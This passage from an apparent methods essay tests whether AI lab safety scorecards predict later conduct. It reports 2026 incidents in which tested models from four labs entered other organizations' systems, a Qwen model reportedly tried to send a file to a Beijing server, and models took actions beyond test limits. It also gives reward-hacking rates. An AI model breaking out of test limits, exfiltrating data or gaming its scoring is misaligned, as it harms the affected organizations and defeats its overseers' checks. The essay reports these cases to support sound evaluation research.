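Hospital ratings agree even less, at least about which hospitals are best. Austin and colleagues compared ratings from four national U.S. systems from mid-2012 to mid-2013. According to the American Hospital Association (2015), 844 hospitals were high performers in at least one system, but only 10% of those were high performers in any other. No hospital was a high performer in all four. Three of the systems also identified poor performers, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that no hospital was a poor performer in all three.

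The 10% figure probably makes the systems look more contradictory than they are. One of the four was a list of America's 100 best hospitals, so it had to leave out at least 744 of the 844. Two systems can also rank hospitals in broadly similar orders but have different hospitals at the top.

But the systems did seem to favor different kinds of hospitals. NEJM Journal Watch reports that U.S. News favored major teaching hospitals, Consumer Reports favored small hospitals, and the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit, appeared to favor private hospitals over public ones. Some of this may reflect real differences in quality, but it could also be method variance. A researcher can look for method variance among AI scorecards by checking whether one consistently favors large labs or labs that publish a lot.

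### When scorecards measure different things

Austin, the lead author of the hospital study, offered a charitable explanation in a statement from Johns Hopkins Medicine (2015). He said that each of the four systems "measured a different construct" and used its own method and weights. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI similarly argues that AI scorecards complement one another because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. It acknowledges that it ranks Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the Index put Google DeepMind ahead.

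SaferAI supports this with details from the two frameworks. Meta commits more explicitly to modeling how its systems could cause harm and describes its post-release monitoring more fully. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The explanation is convincing for this pair of labs, because a company can publish good research, which counts toward the other two ratings, and still write a vague framework.

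The ratings agree less well on culture. xAI has one of SaferAI's highest speak-up scores but an F for governance in the Index. Part of the gap exists because the Index's grade also covers legal structure. But both organizations say they assess whether staff can safely raise concerns, and they use different evidence, which Berg and colleagues would count as a difference in measurement. That difference does not explain why the Index's governance grades match SaferAI's scores for thresholds and safeguards better than SaferAI's scores for governance.

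SaferAI's argument also has a cost for anyone who relies on scorecards as criteria. If the ratings measure different things, a culture instrument can't claim support from whichever one it happens to match. With four unrelated ratings of five labs, the chance that a random ranking would correlate at 0.60 or more with at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-0.175)^4 \approx 54\%.$$

The researcher therefore has to decide which rating covers the same trait, and which ones the instrument *shouldn't* match, before calculating any correlations.

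## Comparing grades with what labs did afterwards

Scorecards that agree can share the same error, so researchers also need to compare them with what labs do later. If reviewers settled a grade before anyone outside the lab knew about an event, the event can't have influenced the grade. If reviewers decide in June that a lab is candid about its failures, and the lab conceals a serious one in August, either the reviewers misjudged the lab or the lab changed.

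The grade can still influence the lab. Max Tegmark told Axios that the Index's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", presumably inside the labs. If a lab improves because of a poor grade, its later conduct will make an accurate grade look wrong.

Researchers also need to measure culture before the behavior they compare it with, for the same reason. They could fairly compare a staff survey from May 2026 with how the labs behaved that summer, but not a survey from October, because by then employees had read about their own lab in the news.

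### Four incidents and nine grades

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 Index on June 3 and published the grades on July 7. By late September, four labs had disclosed or confirmed that models under test had entered other organizations' systems:

- On July 21, OpenAI said that its models had entered the live systems of Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026).
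- On July 30, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organizations, as Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* the next day.
- In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to Xinhua.
- On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

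These are also the four highest-graded labs in the Index. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral seem to have made no comparable disclosure up to early December 2026, though this is based only on a short search of news coverage.

In the closest case, Alibaba's Canadian competitor Cohere reported on October 26 that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. The test environment blocked the attempt, and the model didn't break into anyone's systems. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that critics questioned Cohere's method. In November, Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* described a flaw in an xAI coding tool that exposed users' data, but this was a faulty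 product rather than a model that went beyond the limits of a test.

Someone who expected well-graded labs to have fewer incidents could hardly have been more wrong. All four of the top labs had one, and none of the other five did. If incidents struck four of the nine labs at random, every set of four would be equally likely, and the number of sets is

$$\binom{9}{4} = 126.$$

Only one of the 126 possible sets of four labs consists of the top four, so the probability of this split by chance is about 0.8%. By the usual 5% standard, the grades are significantly related to incidents, but labs with higher grades were more likely to have them.

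But this result depends heavily on which edition the researcher uses. Gemini entered the three companies' systems in May, and Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's tests dated back to April. The reviewers couldn't have read about either case by June 3, so neither affected the grades. Still, grades from June can't predict events that had already happened, so a researcher who wants a prediction should use the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition.

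Meta was sixth of eight labs in that edition, behind xAI and Z.ai, so the top four included only three of the labs that had incidents. The probability of at least three being in the top four by chance is

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{4}{1} + 1}{\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{17}{70} \approx 24\%,$$

which is unremarkable. Meta's gain of 0.22 points between the two editions was enough to turn an ordinary result into an apparently striking one.

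### Why the split says little about culture

Even the 1/126 wouldn't show that good grades cause incidents or that the reviewers ranked the labs wrongly. The public learns of an incident like these only if someone gives the model a demanding test, the model enters a real system during it, and somebody reports it. Let $t$ be the probability of such a test, $b$ the probability of a break-in during the test, and $d$ the probability that the public hears about the break-in. The probability of a public incident is then

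$$P = t \times b \times d.$$

Suppose a careful lab has probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and a careless one has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The careless lab's models are twice as likely to break into something when tested. But $P$ is 0.144 for the careful lab and 0.016 for the careless one, so the careful lab is nine times as likely to have a public incident. These numbers are invented, but the real labs probably differ on all three probabilities.

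The outside firm Irregular ran the Gemini tests, and Hindustan Times reports that it was also involved in similar incidents at the other three labs. Irregular said Google's problem was the same one that had affected other AI companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The incidents may therefore reflect a single fault in one contractor's tests more than separate failures at four labs.

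If only these four labs' models took the faulty tests, no other lab could have been on the list, so the probability of the split is 1. The probability is 1/5 if one more lab's models took them, and 1/15 if two more labs' models did. A researcher would need Irregular's client list to know which figure to use.

The Index also gives credit for outside testing, in its Risk Assessment domain. The four labs with incidents all got at least a D+ there, while none of the other five got above a D-. So outside testing raises a lab's grade and also gives its models more chances to cause this kind of incident.

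Capability matters because a model has to be good at hacking to enter a protected system. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the tests. According to Xinhua, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had switched off some safety filters to measure the models' maximum abilities, so the results reflect those abilities more than how carefully labs release their models. But ability alone may not explain the difference between 17 and two.

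Labs also have different reasons to disclose. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it". A lab that sells powerful models could well benefit from such a story, though Xinhua is China's state news agency and has its own reasons to print this. If an open model from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral broke into something while running on a customer's computer, its maker might never find out. Labs in different countries face different expectations about what they should publish.

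One way to make exposure equal is to give every model the same tests. The startup Gray Swan does this in a tracker it launched in December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of its measures is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

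On this test, the two labs with the highest grades did best, but the lab with the third-highest grade did worse than one with an F. The test evaluates models, and a lab with a poor safety culture could still train a well-behaved model.

### Later events that make a fairer test

How a lab handles an incident is better evidence of its culture than whether it had one. The table suggests four things to record.

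| Measure | Rule | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Count the days from when the lab learned of the incident until it told the affected organization, and until it told the public | Often only the lab knows when it found out |
| Candor | Check whether the lab spoke before reporters did, and whether it left out anything important | A lab that keeps investigating may honestly find more later |
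| Correction | Check whether the lab changed the procedure that failed, and whether an outsider can confirm it | A contractor may have made the change |
| Promises kept | List each promise with its deadline, and check whether the lab met it | Vague promises are easy to keep |

Google's case shows why the rules have to be specific. Irregular told the affected labs about the problem in late July, and Google confirmed its incident on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. The delay was about seven or eight weeks counting from Irregular's notice, but about four months counting from the incident. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. It also said it had made sure the three companies knew and that it had worked with its testing partner on changes, according to Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies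 During a Cybersecurity Test*. A researcher might reasonably rate Google well for correction and poorly for candor.

Anthropic's candor is harder to score. The company disclosed three incidents without waiting for a newspaper to expose them, but it reported a fourth after a researcher had resigned over safety. The first account was incomplete if staff already knew about the fourth incident in July, but finding it later because they kept looking would be a good sign. The scoring rule should depend on when staff first recorded the incident, and if the lab won't disclose that date, the researcher should leave the item unscored.

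The researcher also has to decide when to check for corrections. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that labs and security firms were still reconsidering how to test models in late August. Six months after an incident would be a fairer time to judge whether a lab had changed anything.

To check whether a lab kept a promise, readers need to know what it promised as well as when it was due. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess safety from inside the company, according to the news agency ANI. By early December, OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197*. Whether this keeps the promise depends on what the evaluators can see and publish.

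Labs made some useful promises before the incidents. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in its survey that it had formal response plans with thresholds for escalating a problem, so a researcher could ask whether it followed them in July. The institute also lists survey answers under Alibaba Cloud that include a tested ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours. But Alibaba didn't answer the survey, and the answers may belong to Z.ai, whose incident response the institute praises elsewhere. A researcher should ask the institute whose answers they are before holding either company to them.

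### Flaws that outsiders report

Researchers can rely less on what labs choose to disclose by studying how labs respond when an outsider reports a flaw. In 2025, the security firm Wiz told DeepSeek that anyone could open one of its databases, which contained users' chats. According to the Index, DeepSeek locked the database within about half an hour but never replied to Wiz.

xAI was slower in the Grok case. Engadget reports that the company, by then called SpaceXSI, didn't respond until the security firm that found the flaw tagged Elon Musk on his social network, X. It then took down 24 of its own exposed apps but left other customers' apps open.

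Both labs have an F for governance, but one fixed the problem much faster, and outsiders could see how each responded even if it stayed silent. The DeepSeek case is too old to test the Summer 2026 grades, but a researcher could follow new reports of similar flaws at all nine labs and record how long each lab takes to reply, fix the flaw and warn users. Such a study would mostly measure how well a lab's security team deals with outsiders, so it wouldn't show whether a manager listens to an engineer who doubts an evaluation four days before a launch.

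### Fixing the rules before looking

The researcher should deposit these rules with a third party, like the instrument's scores, before looking at how the labs behaved. If the grades are unrelated to all four measures, and the measures are independent of one another, the probability that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is still

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%.$$

Trying both starting dates for response time would raise it further. A researcher can use the 2026 incidents to write the rules, but anyone who has followed the news already knows how those cases turned out. A proper test needs incidents that become public after the deposit.

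People who don't know the grades should do the scoring. Aviation safety investigators would be a sensible choice, since anyone who works on AI has probably seen the Index. They should leave a lab's score blank if it has no known incident, because a perfect score would reward labs that nobody has tested.

With only four labs, even a fair test is weak. There are 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match the governance grades perfectly 4% of the time. If a ranking with one pair of neighboring labs swapped also counts as a match, the figure rises to 17%. Scoring each lab on several incidents would make its score more reliable, but the researcher would still be comparing only four labs.

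### When the Index absorbs the incidents

The next edition of the Index will probably be useless for this comparison. Its indicator on serious incidents covers whether a company was open about the harm and corrected the problem, which is nearly the same thing the researcher would be measuring.

The Summer 2026 edition already treats one earlier case this way. During a training run, an Alibaba agent acted without permission, and the company's firewall detected this before its researchers noticed. The researchers described it in a paper, and reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed it". If the next panel judges the summer's four incidents similarly, its grades will agree with a researcher's scores for candor and correction partly because both rely on the same events. The governance grades could change too, even though the indicator belongs to another domain, because the same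 reviewers may grade both domains.

A researcher should save the Summer 2026 grades and compare them only with conduct after June 3. A new edition's grades can serve as predictions only for what happens after its own evidence cutoff, and each new round of a staff survey needs a similar cutoff.
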